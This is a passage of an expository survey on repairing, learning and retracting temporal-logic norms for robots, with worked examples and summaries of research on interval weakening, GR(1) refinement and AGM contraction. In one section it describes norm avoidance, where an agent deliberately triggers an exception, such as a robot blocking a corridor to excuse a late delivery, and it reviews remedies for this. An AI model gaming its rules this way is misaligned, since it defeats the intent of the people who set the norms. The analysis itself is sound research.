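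The owner's rule must also be on the list. In the tests, the size limit was always one more than the size of the target, but a real robot wouldn't have the target's size. If the limit is too low, the program may return a wrong formula that happens to fit the labels. Raising the limit takes a lot of time and memory. For one rule of size 7, increasing it from 8 to 9 meant generating 31.4 million formulas, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. A higher limit won't help if the program lacks a fact that matters to the owner. She might allow two parcels on board when both are for the same room, but "pickup" and "deliver" don't record rooms, so she would have to give different labels to runs that are recorded identically.

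One way to soften the effect of mistakes is to keep probabilities instead of deleting formulas. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) assign a very low probability to any formula that contradicts a label, so later answers can in principle restore it, although they still assume that labels are correct. Their robot asks about the run whose estimated chance of being acceptable is closest to 50%. Suppose it gives a probability of 70% to "place the bowl" and 30% to "place the plate, then the bowl". It would learn nothing from placing the plate and then the bowl, because both rules allow that, so it places the bowl alone and asks whether that was acceptable.

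Shah and colleagues also tested their method on people. Each of 27 participants taught a robot arm to set a dinner table by giving two demonstrations and then judging three of the robot's attempts. Twenty-one participants taught a task in which the robot had to place a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl in that order, and a knife and fork at any time. The other six taught a task in which the dinner plate came before the bowl, the knife and fork were optional, and the small plate had to stay off the table.

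The robot then set the table three times for each participant without a mistake. But the formula it rated most likely was exactly right for only 14 of the 21 participants in the first task and 2 of the 6 in the second. It could behave correctly without having identified the rule because it planned to satisfy many of the likely formulas at once. A robot's success is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the right rule. For example, a robot that had wrongly learned that the fork was compulsory in the second task would set an acceptable table every time, so an observer would have no reason to object.

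## Repairing rules that cannot all be met

Roy and Huang's learner starts from nothing when an owner objects to a rule. Other programs keep the formula the agent already has and change as little of it as they can, which researchers call specification repair. Suppose a hospital robot follows the rule "every request is followed by a delivery within 5 minutes":

G(request → F[0,5] deliver)

The brackets in F[0,5] deliver come from metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. If each step lasts one minute, the formula means that a delivery happens between now and five minutes from now. One afternoon a bed blocks the corridor, and the robot delivers at minute 7.

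The late delivery doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. The nurse who made the request may think that the robot broke a good rule and should have taken the lift. But if she says that the delay was fine, or if the robot had no way of arriving sooner, somebody has to change the formula. There are three obvious repairs:

- Widen the limit: G(request → F[0,7] deliver).
- Add an exception: G((request ∧ ¬blocked) → F[0,5] deliver).
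- Drop the rule.

| Run | Original rule | Limit of 7 | Exception | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor, delivery at minute 4 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | allowed |
| Blocked corridor, delivery at minute 7 | violated | satisfied | satisfied | allowed |
| Clear corridor, delivery at minute 7 | violated | satisfied | violated | allowed |
| Blocked corridor, delivery at minute 20 | violated | violated | satisfied | allowed |
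| Clear corridor, no delivery | violated | violated | violated | allowed |

The robot should next ask the nurse, "If the corridor is clear and I take 7 minutes, is that acceptable?" This case is a distinguishing trace for the wider limit and the exception. If she says yes, the exception is wrong, and if no, the wider limit is wrong.

A "no" doesn't prove that the exception is right, because the exception lets the robot take 20 minutes, or never arrive, whenever the corridor is blocked. If the nurse rejects that too, she probably wants 5 minutes for a clear corridor and 7 for a blocked one, which the robot gets by adopting both repairs. The exception also applies only if the corridor is blocked at the moment of the request, so if the bed rolls into the way at minute 2, the robot is still late.

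### Widening a deadline until it holds

Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, automate the first repair. Their algorithm needs a formula, a model of how the system can behave, and one time interval that the user allows it to change. It then works in a loop:

1. A model checker, a program that searches the runs a model allows, looks for one that violates the formula. If there is none, the algorithm returns the formula.
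2. Otherwise, the checker supplies a violating run. The run is infinite, but it consists of a beginning and a cycle that repeats forever, so the algorithm needs to examine only a finite part of it.
3. The algorithm makes the smallest change to the end of the interval that makes the formula true of this run. It extends the interval of an "eventually" and shortens that of an "always". If no change is enough, it reports that no weakening exists.
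4. It returns to the first step with the new formula.

For the hospital robot, the afternoon's run raises the limit from 5 to 7 minutes. If beds in the model can stand in the corridor for longer, the checker might find a delivery at minute 11, which would raise the limit to 11. If a bed can stay there forever and there is no other route, the algorithm reports that no limit works. The staff would then know they need an exception or a second route.

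Andrew and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the strictest interval that the model satisfies, or shows that there is none. The proof relies on the algorithm moving only the end of the interval. A limit of 7 permits everything that a limit of 6 permits, so the possible limits can be ordered from strictest to most lenient. Each counterexample rules out every limit up to a certain point, and the algorithm moves the limit just past that point. If it could also move the start of the interval, some candidates would be neither stricter nor more lenient than others, and there might be no single best one.

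In their main example, a foraging robot should return to its resting place within 3 time units. The algorithm first reported that no weaker version of this rule could be met, because the modelled robot could alternate forever between scanning for food and moving towards it. The researchers had left the battery out of the model, and once they added one that sends the robot home when it runs low, the algorithm relaxed the limit to 20 time units in four iterations.

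The researchers also found that 124 of 419 requirements from eight engineering case studies had an interval the method could weaken. Most of these were deadlines. The other 295 were typically plain "always" or "eventually" requirements with no time limit to change. They didn't run the method on those systems, so the count shows only where it could apply.

The method is for engineers who want to know what a degraded machine can still guarantee. Using it to correct norms would need care, because it takes the system's behaviour as given and changes the rule to match, so a robot that was too slow would get a later deadline. One of the 124 requirements is a regulation that a lung ventilator must run for 120 minutes after a power failure. If a worn battery lasts only 90 minutes, the weakened formula accurately describes the ventilator, but the regulation still requires 120.

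### Rules that clash with each other or with physics

Sometimes no run satisfies all of the robot's rules. Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) developed an early repair method in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. Their program turns the rules and the laws of motion into a list of inequalities. If the list has no solution, a solver picks out a conflicting group that would become solvable if any one of its members were removed. The program traces this group back to the responsible parts of the formula and gives each part some slack, an amount by which a run may miss the original threshold. The laws of motion get no slack. The program then finds the smallest total slack that makes the problem solvable and changes the thresholds or time intervals accordingly.

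In one example, two cars approach a crossing. Under one rule, they must never both be inside a box 1 metre wide around the crossing's centre. The other requires the controlled car to accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s². The car can't obey both. The program shrinks the box by moving one edge 0.26 metres and another 0.07 metres, and the cars still don't collide. A designer can instead tell the program to keep the box and change the acceleration rule. The minimum acceleration then drops from 1.5 to 0.68 m/s², and the car slows down.

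The program shrinks the box because 0.33 is less than 0.82. But the first number is in metres and the second in metres per second squared, so the comparison depends on the units. If the designer had entered distances in centimetres and left the acceleration as it was, shrinking the box would have counted as 33, and the program would have slowed the car instead. Ghosh and colleagues let designers give the parts different weights or protect some of them completely, and a safety margin is an obvious one to protect.

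*A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, October 2026) presents a much faster method that changes only the ends of time intervals. In the main example, a robot must enter a region within 2 seconds and then stay there for 8 seconds. The robot is 7 metres away along one axis and needs at least 3.75 seconds to arrive, so the deadline has to be extended by at least 1.75 seconds.

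The procedure calculates a score in metres from the robot's starting state. It begins with −7 for the distance, subtracts a buffer of 5.38 for the 8-second stay, and adds an allowance of 0.95 for the 2-second deadline. A score of zero or more certifies that the robot can obey the rule. The score here is −11.43, so the procedure converts the deficit r = 11.43 into 14.6 seconds of extra time with the formula r^0.8/0.48. It extends the deadline to 16.6 seconds and recalculates the score, which is now positive, so it accepts the repair.

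If one extension isn't enough, the procedure tries further extensions, starting with the deadline that contributes most to the deficit. It shortens an "always" period only if extending every deadline as far as the user allows would still fail, so a preference for arriving later over staying for less time is built in. A reimplementation of Ghosh and colleagues' method, which Malik ran on the same task, cut the stay from 8 seconds to 6.2. Its planned path also left the region by 5 millimetres between two of the times when the method checks the rules. The older method took about a second, compared with less than a millisecond for Malik's.

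Malik's procedure can still give odd results when it has to shorten a time period. In one test, a drone 4 millimetres from a boundary is moving towards it at 0.17 m/s and must not cross it for 0.2 seconds. The procedure cuts this period by 94%, to 0.012 seconds. By the usual formula for stopping distance, a drone braking as hard as it can (3 m/s²) would overshoot the boundary by less than a millimetre. Most people would rather move the boundary by a millimetre, but the procedure can't change distances.

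### Why "repair not found" doesn't mean impossible

When Malik's procedure runs out of options, it returns "repair not found". A robot that reported this as "that's impossible" could be wrong. The user may have capped the number of attempts too low. One of Malik's tests needs two extensions, so it fails if the cap is one. The user may also have ruled out the necessary change.

The main reason is that a positive score is sufficient but not necessary for the robot to be able to obey the rule. The buffers are generous, so many feasible tasks get negative scores. Malik compared the procedure's results for 1,000 random starting states of a drone with a direct calculation of how far it could fly. The task was feasible from 895 of them, and the procedure failed to certify 394 of those, or 44%. It certified none of the 105 infeasible ones. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a task is feasible,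 provided the drone's controller moves it as the proof assumes, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the task is infeasible.

The same caution makes the repairs larger than necessary. The robot in the main example asked for 14.6 extra seconds when it needed 1.75. If the hospital robot calculated its deadline this way, the nurse might reject the repair even though she would have accepted the smaller one the robot needed.

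### Assuming that the corridor will clear

Another approach keeps the rule and adds an assumption about the environment. This is common with GR(1), a restricted version of LTL in which specifications have the form "if these assumptions hold, the system guarantees the following". If a controller that meets such a specification exists, a program can build it relatively quickly. If not, the environment has a counterstrategy, a way of behaving that makes the system break a guarantee no matter what the system does. For the hospital robot, the counterstrategy is to keep the corridor blocked.

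Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the counterstrategy to find the missing assumption. Their program looks for patterns that hold whenever the environment follows the counterstrategy, such as "from some point on, the corridor is always blocked". The negation, "the corridor is clear again and again", is a candidate assumption. The program adds it and checks whether a controller now exists. If not, it computes a new counterstrategy and continues, up to a depth the user sets. Any solution it finds does allow a controller, but it may miss other solutions.

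This candidate would rule out a permanent blockage but not ensure a delivery within 5 minutes, so the robot would need a stronger assumption about how soon beds move. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) points out that such step-by-step searches can also end with more assumptions than necessary, because they never go back to check whether a smaller set would do.

Alur and colleagues ask the user which facts the new assumptions may mention, and let her choose among the candidates. She needs to be involved because adding an assumption doesn't make it true. If it is false, the robot's guarantee doesn't hold on the days when beds block the corridor.

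### Revising a norm from good and bad runs

The nurse could also label several past runs as good or bad and let a program find a norm that fits. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, study this problem for conditional norms. Each norm has a condition, an obligation or prohibition, and a deadline. The hospital rule has the condition "request", the obligation "deliver" and the deadline "five minutes are up". A robot violates an obligation if the condition occurs and the deadline arrives without the required event. It violates a prohibition if the forbidden event occurs after the condition and before the deadline. Conditional norms aren't temporal-logic formulas, but LTL can express what violates them.

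*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) shows that a designer can relax a norm through any of these parts. In its example, a 10-kilometre road has a speed limit of 15 km/h, and no car should take more than 35 minutes to cover it. At 15 km/h the trip takes 40 minutes, so drivers who obey the norm miss the target. The designer could apply the limit only in heavy traffic, raise it to 20 km/h, or end it halfway along the road. These changes don't work equally well. Raising the limit to 20 km/h allows a 30-minute trip, but if the 15 km/h limit applies only in heavy traffic, the trip still takes 40 minutes whenever traffic is heavy.

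Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues prove that finding a norm that fits a set of labelled runs is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed norm against the runs, but if the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, no program can always find one quickly. Trying every possible norm is impractical because the number of norms grows so fast with the number of facts. With three facts, such as "request", "deliver" and "blocked", a step can be in 2³ = 8 states. Each of a prohibition's three parts picks out a subset of these states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 options per part and 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible prohibitions. A fourth fact raises the total to about 280 trillion.

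Revising an existing norm as little as possible is also NP-complete. The task is to find a norm that fits the runs and is at most m edits away from the old one. If m is large enough to cover every possible norm, this is the same as finding a norm from scratch, so revision can't be easier in general.

These results concern the hardest cases. A robot with few facts and few labelled runs may well find a repair while the nurse waits, but nobody can guarantee that it will. If she proposes a repair herself, such as "not when the corridor's blocked", the robot only has to check it against the stored runs, which is almost immediate. A robot that talks in real time should therefore ask people for repairs as well as labels, and save long searches for after the conversation. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave faster, approximate methods to future work.

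Some sets of labels also have no solution. The 2021 paper gives the example of a good run with the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and a bad run with s₁, s₁, s₂, s₃. No conditional norm can separate them, because conditional norms can't express how often a state repeats. For the same reason, if the robot records only "waiting" for each minute before a delivery, no conditional norm can separate a 5-minute wait from a 7-minute one. To distinguish them, the robot needs a timer among its facts.

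### What counts as the smallest change

All these methods are designed to change as little as possible, but they measure change differently. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest counting the alternatives that an edit adds to or removes from a norm's three parts, and note that other measures are possible. By a simple count of edits, the two repairs for the hospital robot are equally small, since one replaces a number and the other adds a condition.

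Repairs can also be compared by which runs they newly permit. The wider limit permits slow deliveries along a clear corridor, while the exception permits very late ones along a blocked corridor. Neither set contains the other, so this comparison doesn't settle the choice either. Adopting both repairs together permits less than either one alone. By this standard, though, it would be better still to excuse only runs that match that afternoon's in every recorded fact, which would teach the robot nothing about the next blocked corridor.

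The repairs also differ in how often they matter. Suppose the robot gets 1,000 requests a month, and the corridor is blocked for 10 of them. The wider limit loosens the deadline for all 1,000, and a robot that plans around its deadlines may use the extra time every day. The exception affects only 10 requests but removes their deadline. The nurse may prefer the exception if the robot carries clean sheets, but if it carries urgent medicine, she may reject both repairs and want the robot to call for help when it can't get through. The formula doesn't include her reason for wanting 5 minutes, so no measure of a repair's size can settle the choice for her.

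The robot's repair method may also rule out one of the repairs before she hears about the choice. Of the two repairs, interval weakening can produce only the wider limit, and a program that learns conditional norms without a timer can produce only the exception. A robot with only one of these methods would truthfully present its repair as the smallest available, and would have no reason to ask about a slow delivery along a clear corridor.

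In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) want to generate several repairs and compare them, preferring those that keep the original guarantees. Their example is an arbiter that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection on a chip. The specification assumes that the arbiter is always active, and one of its guarantees is that neither device gets access while the arbiter is inactive. The assumption fails when somebody deactivates the arbiter. An earlier method repaired the specification by deleting both the assumption and this guarantee. Georgescu and colleagues point out that either of two weaker assumptions would have preserved every guarantee: that the arbiter becomes active again and again, or that it is active whenever a device has access.

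Even counting the guarantees a repair preserves can be misleading, because a repair can keep a guarantee by assuming it. The assumption "whenever a device has access, the arbiter is active" is logically equivalent to the guarantee "when the arbiter is inactive, no device has access". If the specification is an ordinary if-then statement, an inactive arbiter could grant access and make the assumption false, and the arbiter would no longer have to meet any of its guarantees.

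### Bringing about the exception

An exception for blocked corridors gives the hospital robot a similar loophole. It can avoid an inconvenient delivery by parking a trolley in the corridor before the request comes, and still satisfy the repaired formula. The wider limit doesn't have this weakness, because it has no exception to trigger.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance in a University of Luxembourg doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026). The agents in the thesis learn by trial and error, and their norms are obligations and prohibitions with exceptions, not temporal-logic formulas. In one example, a version of the video game Pac-Man, the player may not eat ghosts except in self-defence when next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during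 the COVID-19 lockdowns so that they would be allowed outside.

Such cases are difficult to separate from legitimate exceptions. Under Alcaraz's definition, an agent may use an exception it didn't cause, but only if it can't reach its goal while complying with the norm. It may also use an exception it caused while properly pursuing another goal that it couldn't have reached otherwise. For example, someone who adopted a dog before the lockdown may walk it.

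The proposed remedy gives the agent separate estimates of how many norms it will violate, how many exceptions it will cause, and how much reward it will get. The agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely. Alcaraz tested three ways of ranking these estimates:

- Lex first minimises violations, then the use of exceptions for which the agent is responsible, and only then maximises reward.
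- Lex-C also puts reaching goals, and then complying with norms even when an exception applies, ahead of reward.
- Lex-O works like Lex-C but forgives an exception that the agent caused on an otherwise compliant route to another goal.

The tests used six tiny simulated worlds, and the table shows which agents behaved correctly in each. The first column of results is for an agent that only maximises reward.

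| Situation | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car may use the pavement because the road is blocked; no detour | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but with a detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| Household uses too little shared energy so that it may buy and store more | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Household uses too little because it shares energy with neighbours | no | no | no | yes |
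| Tram waits until it is late so that it may speed | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tram waits to serve a busy stop, and could make up the time legally | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O got all six right, but Alcaraz built the worlds to match the parts of the definition and decided which behaviour was correct. The results therefore show that the ranking implements the definition in simple, predictable settings, but not that people would agree with it. In the fourth row, Lex-O lets the household buy extra energy after helping its neighbours, and Alcaraz advises readers who disagree to use Lex-C. Alcaraz also says that no existing method can rule out norm avoidance, and that the thesis's own method doesn't cover agents that trigger exceptions for each other.

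The nurse could close the simplest loophole by changing the exception to "unless something other than the robot is blocking the corridor". The robot would then have to record who put each obstacle there. Its other duties might also include moving laundry trolleys, which block the corridor for a few minutes every morning, and she would have to decide whether that excuses a late delivery. Lex-O might excuse it because the robot had a good reason to be there, but a patient waiting for painkillers might think the delivery should have come first.

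## Deleting a rule that other rules imply

The hospital robot has two rules about a ward: never be there at night, G(night → ¬ward), and never be there at all, G¬ward. A nurse who needs a delivery tells the robot, "You may enter the ward at night now." The robot deletes the first rule but stays out of the ward, because the second rule still forbids every visit.

The shopping robot would have had the same problem, since it removes only a rule that exactly matches the request. If the hospital robot instead deletes every stored rule that implies the unwanted one, it deletes both rules and is then allowed to enter the ward during the doctors' morning round. The nurse probably wanted it to keep the rule against daytime visits, G(¬night → ¬ward), but nobody had stored that rule, which only followed from "never enter".

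Sometimes the unwanted rule follows only from several rules together. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two Brazilian rules, that Brasília is the capital and that the federal administration must be in the capital. If a new law moves the administration to Rio de Janeiro, at least one of these rules has to go, but the new law doesn't specify which. A robot might have the rules that the ward is a quiet area and that it must keep out of quiet areas at night, which together keep it out of the ward at night. Dropping the first rule could also let it make noise in the ward, and dropping the second would also let it into every other quiet area at night.

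Maranhão and colleagues also point out that the same amendment can have different effects on two codes that imply the same rules. One robot might store only "never enter", and another might store both "never enter" and "never enter at night". If the nurse replaces "never enter" with "never enter by day", the first robot can make her delivery at night and the second can't.

### Four requirements for giving up a rule

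Logicians call this kind of removal contraction. The standard account is the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It deals with beliefs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, Alchourrón and Makinson had previously worked together on changes in legal codes. Four of the model's six basic requirements, or postulates, matter most for the ward:

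- Closure: the remaining rules include everything they imply. "No visits by day" therefore counts as a rule even though nobody stored it, and it can survive when "never enter" goes.
- Inclusion: contraction adds no rules. The robot can't come out of it with a new duty to visit the ward.
- Success: the remaining rules don't imply the one the robot gave up, unless that rule is a logical truth. The robot in the corridor failed this requirement.
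- Recovery: if the robot adds the deleted rule back, it regains everything it lost. This is meant to prevent unnecessary losses.

The other two require the robot to change nothing if its rules never implied the unwanted one, and to treat logically equivalent wordings alike.

Inclusion doesn't suit defeasible rules, as Governatori and Rotolo observe in the first part of *Changing Legal Systems* (2008). Suppose the robot has a general duty to deliver medicine to the ward, but a night rule blocks this duty at night. When the robot gives up the night rule, it gains a duty to deliver at night.

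Recovery is the most disputed postulate. For the robot to regain "never enter" just by being told "never enter at night" again, it has to keep the odd conditional that if it never enters at night, it never enters at all. Suppose the contraction also let the robot into the ward by day, and the staff have come to rely on daytime deliveries. Cleaners then start polishing the floors at night, so the nurse tells the robot to keep out of the ward and the kitchen at night. Her instruction implies "never enter the ward at night", which together with the conditional bans the robot from the ward by day too.

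The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example. Someone stops believing that George is a criminal, and so also stops believing that he is a mass murderer. If this person then learns that George is a shoplifter, recovery would require them to believe again that he is a mass murderer. Logicians have not yet found a convincing way to contract logically closed sets without recovery.

### Removing a rule by adding runs

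Klumpp and Ribeiro (2025), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, show how to carry out contraction in LTL. They write about beliefs, but the method works for rules if the runs that an agent considers possible become the runs that it may follow. The more runs the robot may follow, the fewer rules it has, so the program removes a rule by adding runs:

1. It represents the rules as a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts or rejects infinite runs. The machine accepts the permitted runs, and the robot's rules are all the LTL formulas that are true of every accepted run.
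2. It checks whether the unwanted rule is among them. If not, it changes nothing.
3. It builds a second automaton that accepts only the most plausible runs that break the unwanted rule.
4. It joins the two automata into one that accepts the runs of both.

In their example, the agent believes that a man called Mauricio will swim infinitely often. To remove this belief, the program adds runs in which he swims today but not infinitely often. The agent still believes that he will swim at some point.

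Klumpp and Ribeiro prove that this method yields every contraction that satisfies the six postulates and has a result that an automaton can represent. Automata can represent patterns that LTL formulas can't, such as a visit every second night with the other nights left open. A robot could therefore end up with rules that it can't write as formulas, and these would be hard to cite in a justification.

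The third step requires a choice. For now, we assume that all the added runs keep the robot out of the ward by day, and we count only the nights, starting with tonight.

| Runs the program adds | What the robot may do afterwards |
|---|---|
| A visit tonight and none later | Visit tonight or never |
| A visit on any single night | Visit on one night at most |
| A visit every night | Visit every night or never |
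| Every pattern with at least one visit | Visit on any nights |

All four choices can satisfy the postulates. The nurse's words fit the last row best, though she may have been thinking only of tonight's delivery. Under the third row, a robot that goes in tonight would have to go in every night, even though this row might look like the most generous permission. Inclusion allows this because "every night or never" already followed from "never".

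### Choices that no program can make

To choose between these rows, the robot needs a preference ordering, which ranks runs by plausibility. A general program must make such a choice for every formula someone might ask it to give up. Klumpp and Ribeiro prove that some ways of making these choices satisfy all the postulates but are uncomputable, meaning no program can carry them out. They state this for every non-finitary logic, one with infinitely many formulas that aren't equivalent to each other, and prove it for a broad class that includes LTL.

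The problem remains even with only a few rules. "Never enter" by itself implies no visit tonight, no visit tomorrow night, and so on forever, and the proof works for any rule set with infinitely many different consequences.

The proof is a counting argument. "Never enter" implies "the first visit isn't on night n" for every n, and at most one of these statements can be false, because there is only one first visit. The nights can be put in any order, such as 3, 1, 7 and so on. To give up a rule, the robot adds runs that break it and whose first visit is on the earliest possible night in that order. Each order gives a different way of contracting. There are uncountably many orders but only countably many programs, so no program can carry out most of these ways of contracting.

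Contraction itself is still computable whenever the choice in the third step is, because programs can already check what an automaton's runs have in common and join two automata. Klumpp and Ribeiro therefore store the preference ordering as another automaton, which reads two runs side by side and accepts if the second is more plausible. With this automaton, a program can compute the most plausible runs that break any given rule.

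But there may be no most plausible run. Suppose the hospital wants the robot to respect the old ban for as long as possible, so the ordering prefers runs with a later first visit. A first visit on night 101 is better than one on night 100, one on night 102 is better still, and so on. Since no run is best, the program adds nothing, and the ban stays in force even though the nurse lifted it.

*Constructive Preference Relations* (Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro, 2026) proves that checking for this fault is undecidable: no program can determine, for every ordering stored in this way, whether each rule that isn't a logical truth has a most plausible run that breaks it. The proof uses orderings built from simple computers that can use only the memory their input occupies. One run ranks above another if it describes the computer's next step, so a computation that never halts produces a chain of ever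 better runs. Mathematicians already knew that no program can decide, for every such computer, whether it could run forever from some state.

A program can still detect an unsound ordering, because a search through all the formulas will eventually reach a rule for which the ordering fails. If the ordering is sound, however, the search may never end. So no fixed set of recipes can produce every sound ordering. If one could, a program could confirm that an ordering was sound by running the recipes until they produced it.

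The AGM model also has two supplementary postulates, about giving up "A and B". They require a second condition: if neither of two runs ranks above the other, any run that ranks above one of them also ranks above the other. A program can check this condition. Gaißer and colleagues suspect that the first check remains undecidable for orderings that meet the second condition, but they leave the question open.

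### Orderings that always work

Designers can avoid the check by building the ordering in a way that guarantees a best run. Gaißer and colleagues give four constructions, which have very different effects on the ward:

- A list of ranks sorts all runs into a fixed number of classes. The hospital could use two, with runs that have no daytime visits above all the others. The program then adds every run with night visits and no daytime ones, and the robot is left with exactly "no visits by day".
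- "The sooner, the better" ranks runs by how soon a chosen formula becomes true. If the formula is "it is night and the robot is in the ward", the program adds the runs with a visit tonight. A robot that goes in tonight may then return at any time, even by day, but one that misses tonight must stay out forever.
- A distance ordering compares each run with the nearest permitted one and takes the largest difference at any single step. If all facts count equally, a run with one night visit, one with a visit every night and one that also has daytime visits are all one fact away. The program adds them all, and the robot loses the day rule.
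- A hierarchy uses one ordering first and a second to break ties. The hospital could first prefer runs without daytime visits, and then runs with at most one night visit. The robot could then visit on one night at most, and never by day.

The distance ordering removes as much as the postulates allow here, even though it sounds like the cautious choice. As with the repairs to the robot's deadline, which change is smallest depends on what the method measures. A designer could keep the day rule by counting a daytime visit as a larger difference than a night visit.

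The negative results matter less for a robot with a few rules, because its designer can choose one of these constructions once and never has to check an arbitrary ordering. The problem also disappears if the robot plans for a limited time. With one true-or-false fact per night and a limit of 30 nights, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible runs, so every contraction is computable in principle. Even the ordering that prefers later visits then has a best run, but it would let the robot into the ward only on night 30.

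A computable result therefore may not be sensible. Neither paper reports an implementation, and both leave the ordering to the designer. The robot could learn most of what it needs by asking the nurse whether it may also come tomorrow night and whether it may come by day.

### Repeal and annulment

The nurse's permission also leaves open how the robot should treat the deliveries it had already refused. Lawyers distinguish two ways of removing a rule. Abrogation, a form of repeal, usually ends the rule from then on and leaves its past effects in place. Annulment removes the rule as if it had never applied, which also cancels its past effects. Terms vary between legal systems, and Maranhão and colleagues note that some annulments take effect only from the date of the court's decision.

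The AGM postulates don't mention time. Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model both kinds of removal without time, but concluded that this works only in part. For example, contracting a rule's conclusion can also remove a conclusion that another rule supports independently. Retroactive changes were even harder to model. The second part of *Changing Legal Systems* therefore adds time to defeasible rules, which aren't temporal-logic formulas. Rotolo (2010) later softened the conclusion in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, arguing that, under some restrictions, methods without the two timelines can capture significant aspects of both kinds of removal.

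Each rule in their system has two dates, one for when it is in force and one for the version of the rule system it belongs to. In their example, a tax rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50%, calculated on 28 February, for anyone whose income has passed $100,000 by 31 January. On 15 February, the legislature cuts the rate to 30%. The rate is therefore 50% for an employee who files on 20 January and 30% for one who files after 15 February, even if their income and the calculation date are the same. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that AI systems that retrieve legal texts also need to distinguish when a rule has effect from when the official system recorded it.

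To see what this means for the hospital, suppose its robot also follows four rules about requests:

1. A request to enter the ward at night is improper.
2. If the robot logs an improper request, the nurse who made it gets a warning.
3. A nurse with a warning needs a supervisor's approval for further requests.
4. A trainee needs a supervisor's approval too.

A trainee asked for a night delivery last week, and the robot logged it. The hospital now withdraws rule 1.

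| Conclusion about the trainee | After repeal | After annulment |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's request was improper | stands | cancelled |
| She has a warning | stands | cancelled |
| She needs approval | stands | stands, because of rule 4 |

Governatori and Rotolo work through an example with this structure. Under repeal, the old conclusions carry over into the new version of the rules, but new night requests are no longer improper. Annulment takes more than deleting rule 1, because rule 2 is still valid and its conditions held when the robot applied it, so the warning would carry over. The system therefore finds every conclusion that could depend on rule 1 and adds rules that mark them as void. If a conclusion has independent support, as the need for approval does, another added rule blocks the mark.

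In some cases, the direct effect of a deleted rule should end while an indirect one survives. In the first part of their study, Governatori and Rotolo describe a 2006 rule that classes people with an income below €5,000 as needy, which entitles them to free council housing. In 2007, the legislature retroactively abrogates this rule, lowers the limit to €3,000 and gives needy people medical aid. Lawyers might argue that someone with an income of €4,000 should keep the house but lose the status of a needy person, because the status would now bring medical aid as well.

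### Whether to reopen past decisions

The logic can either annul or repeal a rule, but somebody has to decide which is appropriate. Courts annul rules because of defects in their origin, such as a faulty procedure, a lack of authority or a conflict with a higher rule. Learned rules can have similar defects. If the robot inferred its ban from a week when painters had closed the ward, the ban was a mistake from the start, and the trainee has a good case for having her warning withdrawn. If the hospital imposed the ban during an outbreak that has since ended, the warning was fair when she got it. The nurse's "now" suggests a repeal, but she may not know where the rule came from.

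Annulment can't deliver medicine that should have arrived last week, so it is useful mainly where an old decision still has effects, such as a warning or a block on future requests. To find these decisions, the robot has to record which rules and facts supported each one. It could also reasonably cancel warnings that rested on a mistaken rule while letting people keep benefits they gained under it in good faith.

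Reopening a decision shouldn't change the robot's account of why it made that decision. The shopping robot had only one list of rules, so it reported that leaving the shop had violated an order its owner gave afterwards. With Governatori and Rotolo's two timelines, an annulment changes the current version of the rules and leaves the earlier version on file. If the trainee asks, the robot can truthfully say that it refused her delivery last week because of the ban, and that her request wasn't improper.

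## A home robot and its user compare what they know

A robot's decision can look wrong to someone just because she and the robot are using different rules or facts. The trainee whose night delivery the hospital robot refused, for example, may never have heard of the ban. Suppose Rosa shares a flat with Ben and a home robot. Ben works late shifts and has taught the robot not to vacuum before nine on Saturdays, but nobody has told Rosa. At seven one Saturday she spills cereal in the hall, and the robot leaves it there until nine.

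Finding and communicating such differences is called model reconciliation. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) consider a robot whose plan is the best one in its own model but not in a person's model. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model, and the smallest complete explanation makes the fewest changes needed for the robot's plan to be the best one there too. Every change must bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so the robot can't justify its plan with something it believes to be false.

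Their models describe actions, goals and a starting state in a planning language, not in temporal logic. But *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the idea doesn't depend on how the models are written, so it also applies to Rosa's rules and the robot's. Both rule sets contain G ¬crumbs, with priority 0, and each hour of crumbs counts as one violation. The robot's set also contains Ben's rule, G(early → ¬vacuum), with priority 1, where "early" means before nine on a Saturday.

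| Plan | Early vacuuming (priority 1, robot's set only) | Hours of crumbs (priority 0, both sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum at seven | 1 | 0 |
| Vacuum at nine | 0 | 2 |

Under Rosa's rules, vacuuming at seven is better. The smallest update adds Ben's rule and its rank to her set. Without the rank, she might assume that clean floors matter more, and the robot's plan would still look wrong. If she had spilled the cereal at ten, vacuuming immediately would have been better under both sets of rules. The smallest update would then have been empty, and she wouldn't have learned about Ben's rule.

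### What a short explanation leaves out

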